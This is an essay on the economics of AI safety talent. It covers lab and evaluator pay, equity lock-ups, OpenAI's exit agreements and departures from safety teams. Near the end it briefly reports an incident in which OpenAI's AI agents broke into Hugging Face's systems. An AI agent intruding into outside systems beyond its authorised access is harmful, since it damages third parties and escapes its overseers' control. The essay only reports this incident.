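Anthropic says that as models improve, research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and a fellow who spends 12 weeks on a mentor's problem gets little practice at either. Publication record was still an obstacle for over 60% of fellows at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, though mentorship had become much less of one. MATS has since started a Residency that is closer to a doctorate or a postdoc. Larkin reports that it lets up to 30 people a year pursue their own agendas for 6 to 24 months, on $155,000 to $285,000 a year.

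### From fewer teachers to fewer independent researchers

Whether a lab's hire reduces the number of independent researchers depends on how many people the mentor trains before and after the move, and on how many of them go on to work outside the labs. The yearly loss is

L = m₀s₀ − m₁s₁ − m₂s₂

where *m* is the number of people trained each year and *s* is the share who become independent safety researchers. The subscript 0 stands for the mentor if they had stayed, 1 for the mentor at the lab, and 2 for whoever replaces them in the old job.

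Suppose a professor who moves to a lab would otherwise have trained two people a year, half of whom would have become independent researchers. At the lab, the professor mentors one fellow a year, who has a one-in-four chance of choosing independent work. If the university hires no replacement, the loss is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 independent researchers a year, or seven or eight over ten years. If the professor mentors four fellows a year, the loss is zero. Four is plausible, because MATS now runs three programmes a year, and a mentor who took one or two fellows each time would train three to six. If the university hired a good replacement, the move would increase the number of independent researchers.

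These numbers are invented, and the formula counts a 12-week fellow the same as a doctoral graduate. But the formula shows why the share of people who stay independent matters as much as the amount of teaching. The alumni surveys don't measure that share.

Because the field is growing, the number of independent researchers could also rise every year and still be lower than it would have been without the labs' hiring. By the estimate above, technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, or grew about 26% a year. Independent organisations may also be shorter of other staff than of researchers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* reports broad agreement that research is not the most neglected career in AI safety, although almost all entry programmes aim at researchers.

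Chandar and Frazier (2026) argue in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that if academics and their students keep leaving for the labs, too little of the knowledge needed to govern AI will remain in the rest of society. They work at Stanford and the University of Texas, and have watched colleagues leave both universities. They call the place where AI expertise now gathers the "Silicon Tower". People inside it use models months ahead of the public ones, and the median OpenAI researcher has AI agents that do 3.1 days' worth of work for each day of human labour.

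This is a good reason to worry about who understands AI, but a less obvious reason to stay at a university. If the most important knowledge exists only inside labs, a professor who turns down a lab's offer won't have it either. The professor does keep the freedom to criticise the lab and to teach students who may work for a regulator. But outsiders also need some access to the labs' models, and keeping professors at universities doesn't secure that.

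### Advice to universities

Sanders and Schneier advise universities not to compete on pay in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (2026). *Nature* published their commentary online on 17 February 2026 and in print two days later, as *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*. Schneier reposted it in March as *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*.

One proposal is for universities to build AI as a public good, and the example given is Apertus, a language model from two Swiss technical universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its makers released the training data and the development process along with the model. Safety researchers studying why the model behaves as it does can therefore look at what it learned from, which commercial labs rarely allow. But Apertus does not try to match the most capable models, so researchers can't use it to learn what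 dangers those models pose.

Sanders and Schneier would also spread pay more evenly, with higher stipends for graduate students, higher salaries for postdocs and slower growth in pay for well-known professors. A university that skipped one $100,000 raise could give 20 students $5,000 more each. This would help younger academics, who leave most often. But holding down senior pay could lead more tenured professors to leave, and Gofman and Jin found the clearest harm to students when tenured professors left.

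They accept that risk because they believe science depends more on teams than on stars. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations had more impact, even excluding self-citations. That supports paying the whole team properly, but it doesn't show that a team does as well after losing its leader.

Sanders and Schneier's cheapest proposal, which may also be the most useful for AI safety, is for tenure committees to reward academics who advise governments, maintain free software or help nonprofits. Safety researchers do a lot of this work, and they often publish it as reports and blog posts that count for little in a traditional promotion case. Sanders and Schneier also want universities to protect researchers from corporate and political interference, which would matter to anyone whose job is to find fault with a powerful company's product.

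### A study that would measure the effect

Researchers could estimate each part of the formula separately. To estimate how much a move to a lab reduces teaching, they would list everyone who supervised safety research at a university or nonprofit over the past ten years, then compare those who moved to a lab with those who moved to another employer outside the labs. For each supervisor, they would count the people trained each year from five years before the move to five years after it, including anyone trained by a replacement. A Poisson regression would suit these small counts and avoid the problems caused by adding one to each count before taking logs. Supervisors who move to a lab may already have been losing interest in teaching, so the researchers should check whether training was already following different trends in the two groups before the moves.

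MATS could measure the mentor's influence on later careers with a lottery. It would ask lab mentors and independent mentors to rank the same applicants, then take the applicants both groups wanted and assign each at random to a lab mentor or an independent one. Any later difference in how many work outside the labs would come from the mentor's employer, not from the sort of person who applies to a lab.

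Such a trial is feasible. Suppose half of the fellows with independent mentors go on to independent safety work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35% among those with lab mentors, researchers would need about 170 fellows in each group. If half of each MATS intake of 120 joined the lottery, six intakes would be enough, which would take two years at the current pace.

The researchers should then follow everyone for at least three years and record each person's employer and main task, to distinguish between safety work at a lab, product work at a lab and work for an independent evaluator. They should also look up people who don't reply. MATS's analysis treats a missing answer as a "no", and Clay's profiles leave out people who never mention their fellowship, so both could easily miss fellows who left the field.

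## What people accept in place of higher pay

A MATS fellow with offers from a lab and an independent evaluator has more to compare than salary. The evaluator can offer the freedom to criticise any company in public, while the lab has the newest models and far more computing power. Whether these advantages make up for lower pay depends on how much the fellow values them and how large the pay gap is.

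### A rule for choosing between two jobs

A person will take the lower-paid of two jobs if

lower pay + *v* ≥ higher pay

Here *v* is the money value the person puts on the non-pay features of the lower-paid job, minus the value they put on those of the higher-paid job. It is the most pay they would give up to take the lower-paid job, also called their personal compensating differential.

Suppose an evaluator pays two researchers $300,000 a year each, and a lab offers them $400,000 each. Maya values the evaluator's independence at $250,000 a year, and Tom values it at $50,000. Assume for now that the lab offers only money. The evaluator's job is worth $550,000 to Maya, so she stays. It is worth $350,000 to Tom, so he leaves, although a raise of $50,000 would have kept him.

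If the lab multiplies its offer by five, to $2 million, both leave. The evaluator would have to pay Maya $1.75 million and Tom $1.95 million to keep them. A fivefold difference is realistic at the very top. In the Census data for 2021, the pay threshold for the top 1% of AI researchers was about five times as high in industry as in academia.

People may be willing to give up a share of their pay for independence rather than a fixed amount. Maya, for example, might give up 40% of whatever a rival offers. She would then turn down $400,000 for any salary above $240,000, but she would want at least $1.2 million to turn down $2 million. To stay on $300,000, she would have to give up 85% of the $2 million. Under either rule, only people who would refuse the lab's job at almost any salary would stay.

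### What biologists gave up in order to publish

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, measured how much salary researchers give up for freedom in their work by comparing job offers made to the same person. Comparing the salaries of different people measures this poorly, because the most able researchers tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at leading universities and medical centres. According to *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes, the main sample had 164 offers to 66 people who had each received more than one. Stern recorded the base salary of each offer, whether the employer allowed and encouraged publication, and whether the biologist could continue their existing research.

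Science-oriented employers, such as those that let staff publish, offered salaries about 17% lower. (The coefficient was −0.19 on a logarithmic scale, which Williams rounds to a 20% discount.) A biologist offered $100,000 by a secretive company could expect about $83,000 from one that allowed publishing. Stern found this discount when comparing offers made to the same person, but not when ignoring who had received each offer. It also appeared among company jobs alone, so it does not just reflect low university pay.

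The discount may understate how much the biologists valued publishing. A company can benefit from letting its scientists publish, for example by keeping up with outside research, and the scientists may bargain for part of the gain. Suppose a biologist would give up $27,000 a year to publish, but publishing makes her worth $20,000 more to the company, and she gets half of that in pay. Her salary would be only $17,000 lower. The discount may also reflect ambition more than love of science, since publications help people get their next job.

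*How much does it cost to be a scientist?* compared pay in universities and industry and found a similar figure. The gap was 28% before adjustment and 13% after adjusting for personal characteristics and for how people choose between the two sectors.

Discounts of this size are much too small to offset the pay gap in AI. In 2021, the pay threshold for the top 10% of AI researchers was nearly three times as high in industry as in academia, and even after a 17% discount, the industry figure is more than twice the academic one. A researcher choosing between these two salaries would have to give up 64% of the industry salary to stay in a university. Some people do accept this, but Stern's data on biologists can't be used to estimate how many, because none of them were offered a choice between such different salaries. Stern's method would suit AI safety well because strong candidates often have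 offers from several kinds of employer, and data on even 66 of them would be a useful start.

Even a modest pay discount can affect where research should happen. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) built a model in which universities let scientists choose their own projects and pay them less, while companies pay more and direct the work. Williams illustrates the model with a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. If each stage has a 50% chance of success, the project is worth about $10 million before the first stage and $5 billion before the last. Saving $100,000 on a salary matters at the first stage but hardly at all at the last, when it is more important to keep everyone working on the drug. By the same reasoning, universities and nonprofits have their best chance of competing for safety researchers in early, speculative work, where researchers value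 the freedom to choose problems and labs have less reason to pay for control.

### Which doctoral students prefer academic work

People vary widely around Stern's average. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students. Those who preferred industry cared less about independence, publishing and recognition from other scientists, and more about salary and access to resources.

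A later survey, published as *The declining interest in an academic career* (Roach and Sauermann, 2017), followed 854 PhD students at 39 American universities from 2010 to 2013. Students rated how attractive they found a university research post, "putting job availability aside". Early in the PhD, 80% found it attractive. Three years later, 55% of all students still did and 25% had lost interest, while some of the 20% who were not interested at the start had become so. Computer scientists were the least likely to lose interest, at 15%, but the survey included only 87 of them.

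About 80% of the students who lost interest considered salary important, the same as among students who remained interested, and that share hardly changed over the three years. But the share of them who considered freedom important fell from 86% to 61%, and the share interested in basic research fell from 87% to 53%. In terms of the rule above, *v* had fallen, so a company no longer needed to pay as much to attract them. The survey ended in 2013, however, and salary may matter more to computer science students now that the gap is so much larger.

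These preferences seem to predict where people end up. *Academia or Industry?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2024), a preliminary draft, followed more than 3,000 people with doctorates from graduate school into full-time jobs. The preferences they had stated as students explained who entered industry and who got a tenure-track post, but their ability did not. This is encouraging for employers outside the labs because it suggests that many people who choose lower-paid research could have got jobs at companies. But ability may matter more in AI. Miserocchi and colleagues found that having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference raised a researcher's chance of joining a large technology firm.

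In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach also tried to measure how much extra pay each person would want in exchange for giving up publishing, using data on more than 1,900 PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give it up for almost any amount of money. But over a third of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry would give it up without any extra pay. Permission to publish is therefore a strong attraction for some recruits but makes no difference to others.

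Candidates who thought they were very able, and those from top institutions, would give up more pay for the right to publish, but they were still more expensive to hire when the employer allowed publishing. For example, an exceptional researcher might want $300,000 with the right to publish and $400,000 without it, while an average one might want $200,000 and $220,000. Offering the right to publish would save an evaluator $100,000 on the exceptional researcher and $20,000 on the average one, but the exceptional researcher would still cost $100,000 more.

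Why people want to publish may affect how long they stay. In *The Price of Silence*, which drew on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach conjectured that people who accept lower pay to build a reputation may later ask for more money or leave, while those who care about sharing knowledge for its own sake have less reason to. This is a plausible problem for an evaluator, because a researcher's published work on dangerous capabilities would also advertise their skills to labs.

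### Whether higher pay attracts less committed people

An evaluator or government institute that raises its salaries might attract people who care less about its mission. At a low salary, people with good alternatives apply only if they care about the work, but a higher salary also attracts people who want the money.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, showed that this argument depends on how ability and public motivation are related. If the two are unrelated, a raise brings in more able applicants who are less motivated on average. But if more able people also tend to be more motivated, and their outside earnings rise faster with ability than the value they put on public service, low pay keeps out the people the employer wants. A raise then attracts applicants who are both more able and more motivated.

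Dal Bó and colleagues tested how pay affects recruitment in 2011, when the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. The government advertised in 106 places. In 65 of them, chosen at random, the job paid 5,000 pesos a month (about $500), and in the other 41 it paid 3,750. Applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos in their last job, so for a typical applicant the higher salary was a raise and the lower one was a pay cut. Applicants took a three-hour test of intelligence, personality and motivation for public service. The government then made offers to eligible applicants at random, which let the researchers measure how pay affected acceptance.

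| Outcome | Effect of paying a third more |
|---|---|
| Number of applications | 26% more |
| Applicants' previous earnings | 22% higher |
| Applicants' IQ score | 0.19 standard deviations higher |
| Applicants' public service motivation | 0.09 standard deviations higher |
| Offers accepted | 58%, up from 43% |

The higher salary attracted slightly more motivated applicants, whereas critics of high public pay would expect it to attract less motivated ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average applicant at the higher salary was more motivated than about 54% of applicants at the lower one. Together, the increases in applications and acceptances imply that the government could recruit about 70% more people by paying a third more.

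Better pay also made up for unattractive features of the job. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, each extra ten kilometres from home reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the lower salary and had almost no effect at the higher one.

The applicants answered questions about their motivation as part of a job application, so they had a reason to exaggerate. This was true at both salaries, so the comparison between salaries is more reliable than the scores themselves. The study did not measure how well people worked after the government hired them.

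*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that measured performance, but varied career prospects rather than pay. The researchers worked with the government when it created a new health worker post in 48 rural districts. Half the districts, chosen at random, displayed posters that offered a chance to "boost your career" and rise to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer. Posters in the other half invited people to serve their community. Neither poster mentioned a salary.

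All the recruits had the same job, trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied, not from their incentives on the job. To check this, Ashraf and colleagues gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards that described possible benefits of the job. When they arrived, recruits from the career districts gave 38% more weight to career opportunities than the others did. In a second survey 22 months later, the difference had disappeared.

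The career posters attracted applicants who were more talented on average but less concerned with helping others. Among the most talented applicants, though, concern for others did not differ between the two groups. Ashraf and colleagues argue that very able people have good alternatives, so those who apply for a modest rural health post must care a lot about the work. The selection panels chose mostly on talent, and the people they hired from the career districts were abler and just as public-spirited. These recruits visited 29% more households and held twice as many community meetings, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%. They were no more likely to leave the job than the other recruits, and by 2019 only five of the 307 health workers from both groups had applied for higher professional training.

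Ashraf and colleagues cite a less favourable study, Deserranno (2019), in which the expectation of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying for a nonprofit job that combined health promotion with commercial work. A safety job at a frontier lab also mixes public and commercial purposes, so this finding may be a better guide to labs than the two government experiments.

The Mexican and Zambian results suggest that a moderate raise at evaluators and government institutes is unlikely to worsen the applicant pool, provided the employer selects carefully. MATS gets about 18 applicants per offer, so employers that recruit from similar pools can be selective. But pay in the Mexican experiment rose by only a third, and neither experiment shows how committed people would be if an employer paid five times as much as its rivals.

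### How regulators lose people to banks

Banks and their regulators have long competed for the same staff. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) models this competition for workers of differing ability. In the model, regulators get something besides their salary, such as the satisfaction of serving the public or skills that will be useful later. Banks' pay depends more on performance, so it rises faster with ability.

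An example with invented numbers shows how people choose between employers. Suppose a bank pays $100,000 per unit of ability, while a regulator pays everyone $200,000. Each person values serving the public at $150,000, so the regulator's job is worth $350,000 to each of them. In a boom, the bank's pay rises by half.

| Ability | Bank pay in normal times | Choice | Bank pay in a boom | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
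| 1 | $100,000 | Regulator | $150,000 | Regulator |
| 2 | $200,000 | Regulator | $300,000 | Regulator |
| 3 | $300,000 | Regulator | $450,000 | Bank |
| 4 | $400,000 | Bank | $600,000 | Bank |
| 5 | $500,000 | Bank | $750,000 | Bank |

In normal times, the desire to serve the public helps the regulator keep the person with an ability of 3, who could earn $100,000 more at the bank. The two most able people still become bankers, so bankers are more able than regulators on average. Some very able people will choose regulation if they care about it enough. For example, someone with an ability of 5 who valued public service at $350,000 would be a regulator in normal times, but not in a boom.

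The boom adds $50,000 to what the bank would pay the least able person and $150,000 to what it would pay the regulator's most able person, so the regulator loses its most able staff first. Bond and Glode predict that misbehaviour by bankers also rises in booms, which makes sense if regulators are weakest when banks are growing fastest and so catch less of it.

Bond and Glode also extended the model to cover whole careers. Young regulators gain skills on the job, and the best of them move to banks in mid-career. If experience adds one unit of ability, an employee who rises from 2 to 3 could earn $300,000 at the bank and stays at the agency, while one who rises from 3 to 4 could earn $400,000 and leaves. This movement of staff between a regulatory agency and the firms it examines is known as the revolving door. It helps the agency in one way, because some able young people will accept low pay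 for the training. An agency could keep more of them by paying more, as some American financial regulators do.

Data on American bank regulators support part of this account. Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that more people become regulators when the economy is doing badly, as one would expect if banks' offers are less attractive then. The researchers found little support for the popular suspicion that regulators go easy on banks in return for jobs. They thought the evidence better fitted a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people learn things as regulators that are valuable to banks.

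### How well the model fits AI

Several of Bond and Glode's assumptions describe AI fairly well. Labs' pay rises steeply with perceived ability, unlike pay on government salary scales, and has grown with investment in AI. Evaluators and institutes give their staff skills that labs want, such as drawing out an AI model's full abilities or designing tests that it can't easily recognise. If Bond and Glode's model applies, these employers should expect to lose their best people after a few years, and to lose more of them while investment is rising.

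The assumption that public motivation pulls people away from the higher-paying employer fits worst. A lab's safety team can also offer a sense of purpose, along with unreleased models and enough computing power for large experiments. Carlini chose Anthropic mainly because it seemed the place to have the most impact in the near term. If the higher-paying employer in the table also offered a benefit worth $150,000, it would cancel out the regulator's benefit, and the person with an ability of 3 would leave the regulator even without a boom. If researchers value the lab's benefits more than the outside employer's, *v* is negative, and the outside employer would have to pay more than the lab to attract them.

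Commercial employers can get able people to accept lower pay. *Can technology startups hire talented early employees?* followed 2,394 science and engineering PhDs into their first industry jobs and found that those at startups earned about 17% less. The gap persisted through their early careers and was largest for the most able workers. If AI labs once attracted people despite lower pay, they can now offer many of the same benefits with a much higher salary.

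But a lab can't offer independence from itself, so researchers who think they can do the most good by checking a lab's claims will still put a high value on an outside job, however inspiring the lab's mission is. Others object to labs' work and would want extra pay to join one. Whether applicants think outside scrutiny is a good way to reduce AI risk may therefore matter more to an evaluator than how much they care about that risk. The motivation scores used in Mexico would not distinguish between the two.

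A boom in AI may also increase people's motivation to work on safety, while there is no obvious reason a boom in banking would. As models become more capable, labs can pay more, but the dangers also seem more urgent. The number of people in technical safety research roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while investment in AI was rising fast. This growth suggests that higher pay for other AI work has not emptied the field, but the figure includes labs' own safety staff, so it does not show that outside employers kept their best people.

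A regulator who becomes a banker stops regulating, but an evaluator who joins a lab's safety team may go on doing similar research with better equipment. The public still loses someone who could report a problem without the lab's permission. How serious that loss is depends partly on access. Bank regulators can usually demand to see a bank's records, but evaluators often see only what a lab chooses to show them, so even a brilliant evaluator will miss a problem the lab has hidden.

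In Bond and Glode's model, mid-career workers move from the regulator to the bank, but some researchers have gone the other way, leaving labs for METR. Wealth may help explain these moves. If Maya accepts the lab's offer of $2 million a year and stays for four years, she will have earned $8 million before tax. Another million would then make less difference to her life than the first did, and she might value independence more than the $1.7 million a year she would lose by returning to the evaluator. But she would also lose any unvested shares, which gives her a reason to stay.

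## Safety teams inside frontier labs

Frontier labs publish pay ranges for safety jobs, partly because California requires employers to state a salary range in job advertisements. The requirement doesn't cover shares, so the ranges leave out what may be the larger part of the pay.

### What labs advertise

OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* advertisement offers $380,000 to $500,000 a year plus shares. The researcher will train AI agents to avoid harmful actions and measure whether the training worked. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertisement offered a similar salary, $350,000 to $500,000, for running experiments on how to understand and steer powerful AI systems.

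| Employer | Job | Salary before shares |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agent safety | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Safety oversight | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Robustness and safety training | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Frontier risk mitigations | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Misalignment research | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment science | $350,000–$500,000 |

OpenAI has raised at least one of these ranges. An earlier copy of its *Researcher, Safety Oversight* advertisement listed $295,000 to $445,000, so the bottom has since risen by 29% and the top by 12%. The jobs still on the lower range may have older advertisements. Anthropic's figures show no clear trend. One older advertisement listed $315,000 to $340,000, while another, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, listed a wider range of $280,000 to $600,000, probably because it covered several levels of seniority.

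It is harder to say whether researchers who make models more capable earn more than safety researchers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes the safety job with the lower pay range, on a team preparing for AI that can improve itself, and compares the salary to that of a senior machine-learning engineer at a frontier lab. A job board that listed Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) at $350,000 put the median for 89 research engineering jobs at $300,000. But the median covers employers of all kinds, so the gap mostly reflects how well frontier labs pay. A fair comparison would match safety and capability jobs at the same lab and level, and include shares, which labs don't publish.

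There is some reason to expect safety and capability researchers' salaries to be close. OpenAI's agent safety team doesn't require safety experience and looks for people who are good at training and testing frontier models. They could also take capability jobs, so OpenAI has to offer them about as much, as Glode and Lowery's 2012 draft would predict. Any large difference is more likely to be in shares or at the very top of the pay scale, where the best-documented record offers of 2025 went to people hired to build models.

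### How shares tie people to a lab

Suppose a lab grants a new researcher $1.6 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, and the share price rises fivefold in the first two. The vested and unvested halves are now worth $4 million each, and if she resigns she keeps only the vested half. Staying therefore earns her $2 million a year in shares on top of her salary, although the lab originally promised her only $400,000 a year. An evaluator that wants to hire her has to compete with the $2 million.

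Two years later, if the share price is unchanged and the lab has granted her nothing more, she has $8 million in shares and her salary is her only financial reason to stay. A rising share price therefore gives recent recruits a reason to stay and makes it easier for early ones to leave. The most sought-after researchers can weaken this incentive to stay by negotiating. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, lists favourable vesting schedules among their perks.

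Private companies usually restrict the sale of their shares, so employees can own valuable stock and still be unable to afford a house. Some Anthropic staff got around this by selling part of their holdings privately to investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. In November 2026, the company sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each.

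Anthropic's IPO made many of its staff very wealthy. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. Early employees normally receive far more shares than later ones, so a typical employee probably has much less than the average. The value of these holdings also changes quickly. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended that week at $88.30, but by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported.

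Employees couldn't sell all their shares at once. Companies that go public usually impose a lock-up, a period in which existing shareholders agree not to sell, and The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual. Under the filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), current and former employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers could start selling on the first day of trading, but as a group they could sell at most 10% of their locked-up holdings.

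MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) put that first release at up to 315 million shares, which would be worth $26 billion at the offer price. Four more releases between 15 December and 2 February total about 1.3 billion shares and also cover other shareholders. Another 1.7 billion shares are released after the company reports its 2026 results, and the rest follow in stages over the next year.

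A lock-up gives employees a reason to care about the share price after they leave, but no reason to stay, because people who resign keep their vested shares and can sell them on the same dates as their former colleagues. A former safety researcher with $10 million in locked-up shares would lose $500,000 if public criticism of the company lowered the price by 5%. One person's criticism would rarely have that much effect, but a disclosure about a serious danger might.

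### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI once used shares to discourage criticism much more directly. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage it, which also forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose their vested shares. (Strictly speaking, these were "profit participation units", which entitled staff to part of the company's future profits.)

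Employees normally keep their vested shares when they leave, but under OpenAI's terms someone could have lost $2 million worth for a single critical remark. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at the company, refused to sign the terms when he left in April 2024, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

After Piper's article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published documents containing it, some with Altman's signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had promised not to disparage them in return.

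OpenAI's threat to take away former employees' shares could have kept them quiet even if the company never meant to carry it out, because they could only find out by risking the shares. The threat also helps explain why outsiders heard so little from former staff before 2024. Anthropic had a related problem on a smaller scale. In July 2024, it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

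This kind of pressure is harder to apply once a company is publicly listed. A private company can decide who takes part in its share sales, but owners of listed shares can sell them without asking the company once a lock-up ends.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Competition for staff may also change how safety researchers spend their time. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) models firms that compete for workers whose jobs combine a task that is easy to measure with one that isn't. The firms can't identify the most able workers in advance, so they use bonuses for measurable output to attract them. These bonuses draw effort away from the other task.

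Suppose two labs each pay every safety researcher $400,000. A strong researcher completes a planned safety test in two and a half weeks, and an average one takes five. Both spend 30 weeks a year on planned tests and 20 weeks looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Each completed test is worth $40,000 to the lab, and each week of searching is worth $20,000.

One lab then changes its offer to $200,000 plus $25,000 per test. The strong researcher completes 12 tests a year and would earn $500,000, so she moves. The average researcher completes six and would earn $350,000, or slightly more if he searched less, so he stays. The lab has attracted only the person it wanted, without judging anyone's ability.

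In her new job, she earns another $10,000 for every week she moves from searching to testing. She moves ten weeks, completes 16 tests and earns $600,000. The lab gains four tests, worth $160,000, but loses ten weeks of searching, worth $200,000, so her work is worth $40,000 less to the lab even though she is paid more.

The first lab could try to win her back with a higher flat salary. We assume she enjoys the searching enough to accept $550,000 without a bonus. Since the lab can't tell strong applicants from average ones, it would have to pay the average researcher $550,000 too. It would make more profit by copying its rival's bonus and keeping the old salary for anyone who prefers it.

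| | Flat $550,000 for both | Bonus for one, flat $400,000 for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Tests completed | 18 | 22 |
| Weeks of searching | 40 | 30 |
| Value of the work to the lab | $1.52 million | $1.48 million |
| Pay | $1.1 million | $1 million |
| Left for the lab | $420,000 | $480,000 |

Both labs end up paying bonuses that make the work less valuable, and neither can stop without losing its best people. Bénabou and Tirole find that some competition helps, because an employer with no rivals tends to reward effort too little, but intense competition does harm. They also find that a cap on bonuses can help, though firms may avoid it by using other, more wasteful rewards.

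The loss could be much greater in safety work than in this example, because most of the benefit of preventing an accident goes to people outside the lab. If each week of searching were worth another $100,000 to the public, the ten lost weeks would cost the public $1 million, and neither lab would count that loss.

The model predicts that as competition for safety staff increases, staff at labs will spend more time on work with countable results, such as test scores and launch reports. They will spend less on work such as investigating an odd result or arguing for a delay, because nobody can count the accidents that such work prevents.

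But labs may not reward safety staff in this way. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) mentions performance-related bonuses for eligible employees without saying what counts as performance. Shares, which probably matter more, reward the success of the whole company. An employee with Anthropic's average holding of $44 million would lose $440,000 if the company's value fell by 1%, whether because of an accident or a delay for extra testing. Shares therefore encourage safety work that is good for the company, such as preventing accidents that would lower its value, and discourage safety work that costs it sales.

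David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI, resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care (according to The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He also argued that the company's habit of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safeguards.

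Robinson's account fits the prediction, since a launch report is a visible product with a deadline. But deadlines would displace slower work even if everyone received a flat salary, and Robinson blamed the company's culture, not its bonuses. To test the model, a lab could compare how its safety staff spent their time before and after it changed how it calculated bonuses. Labs have the records to do this, though nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

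### Why safety staff have left

None of the best-known people to leave labs' safety teams since 2024 cited low pay as the reason. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as joint head of OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI had set up the team the year before to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Soon afterwards, OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other groups, and Leike joined Anthropic.

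Miles Brundage left OpenAI that October because he wanted more independence and fewer limits on what he could publish. The company disbanded his team, which had advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI. In February 2026, it also disbanded its mission alignment team and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". Achiam had left by July. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) reported that Chloé Bakalar's departure in August was one of several prominent exits within weeks.

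When a reorganisation moves safety researchers into product teams, they may have more influence over the models, or they may have less time for work that doesn't help the next launch. An outsider can't tell which has happened from an announcement that a safety team no longer exists.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 for reasons of conscience. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, said that both companies were speeding towards AI that improves itself without adequate safety measures, and that many people in the industry "earnestly believe it could kill us all", according to SC Media UK's *Researcher resigns from Anthropic citing existential risks from self-improving AI*. Curi reports that several colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns but stayed at Anthropic, so belief in the danger can't be enough to explain who leaves.

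OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026, so their case differs from those of researchers who chose to leave. The company told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed they handled sensitive information outside its procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the alleged leak was to an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until then (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). OpenAI answered that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

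Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, linked the three dismissed employees to the investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That link makes the dismissals look more serious, but it doesn't show who is right. Achiam sensibly pointed out that everything depends on what sort of information they shared. A lab has good reason to dismiss someone who passes on the design of an unreleased model. But if they shared evidence of a danger that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, the public may have lost more from the dismissals than OpenAI gained. Neither side has published enough detail to settle this.

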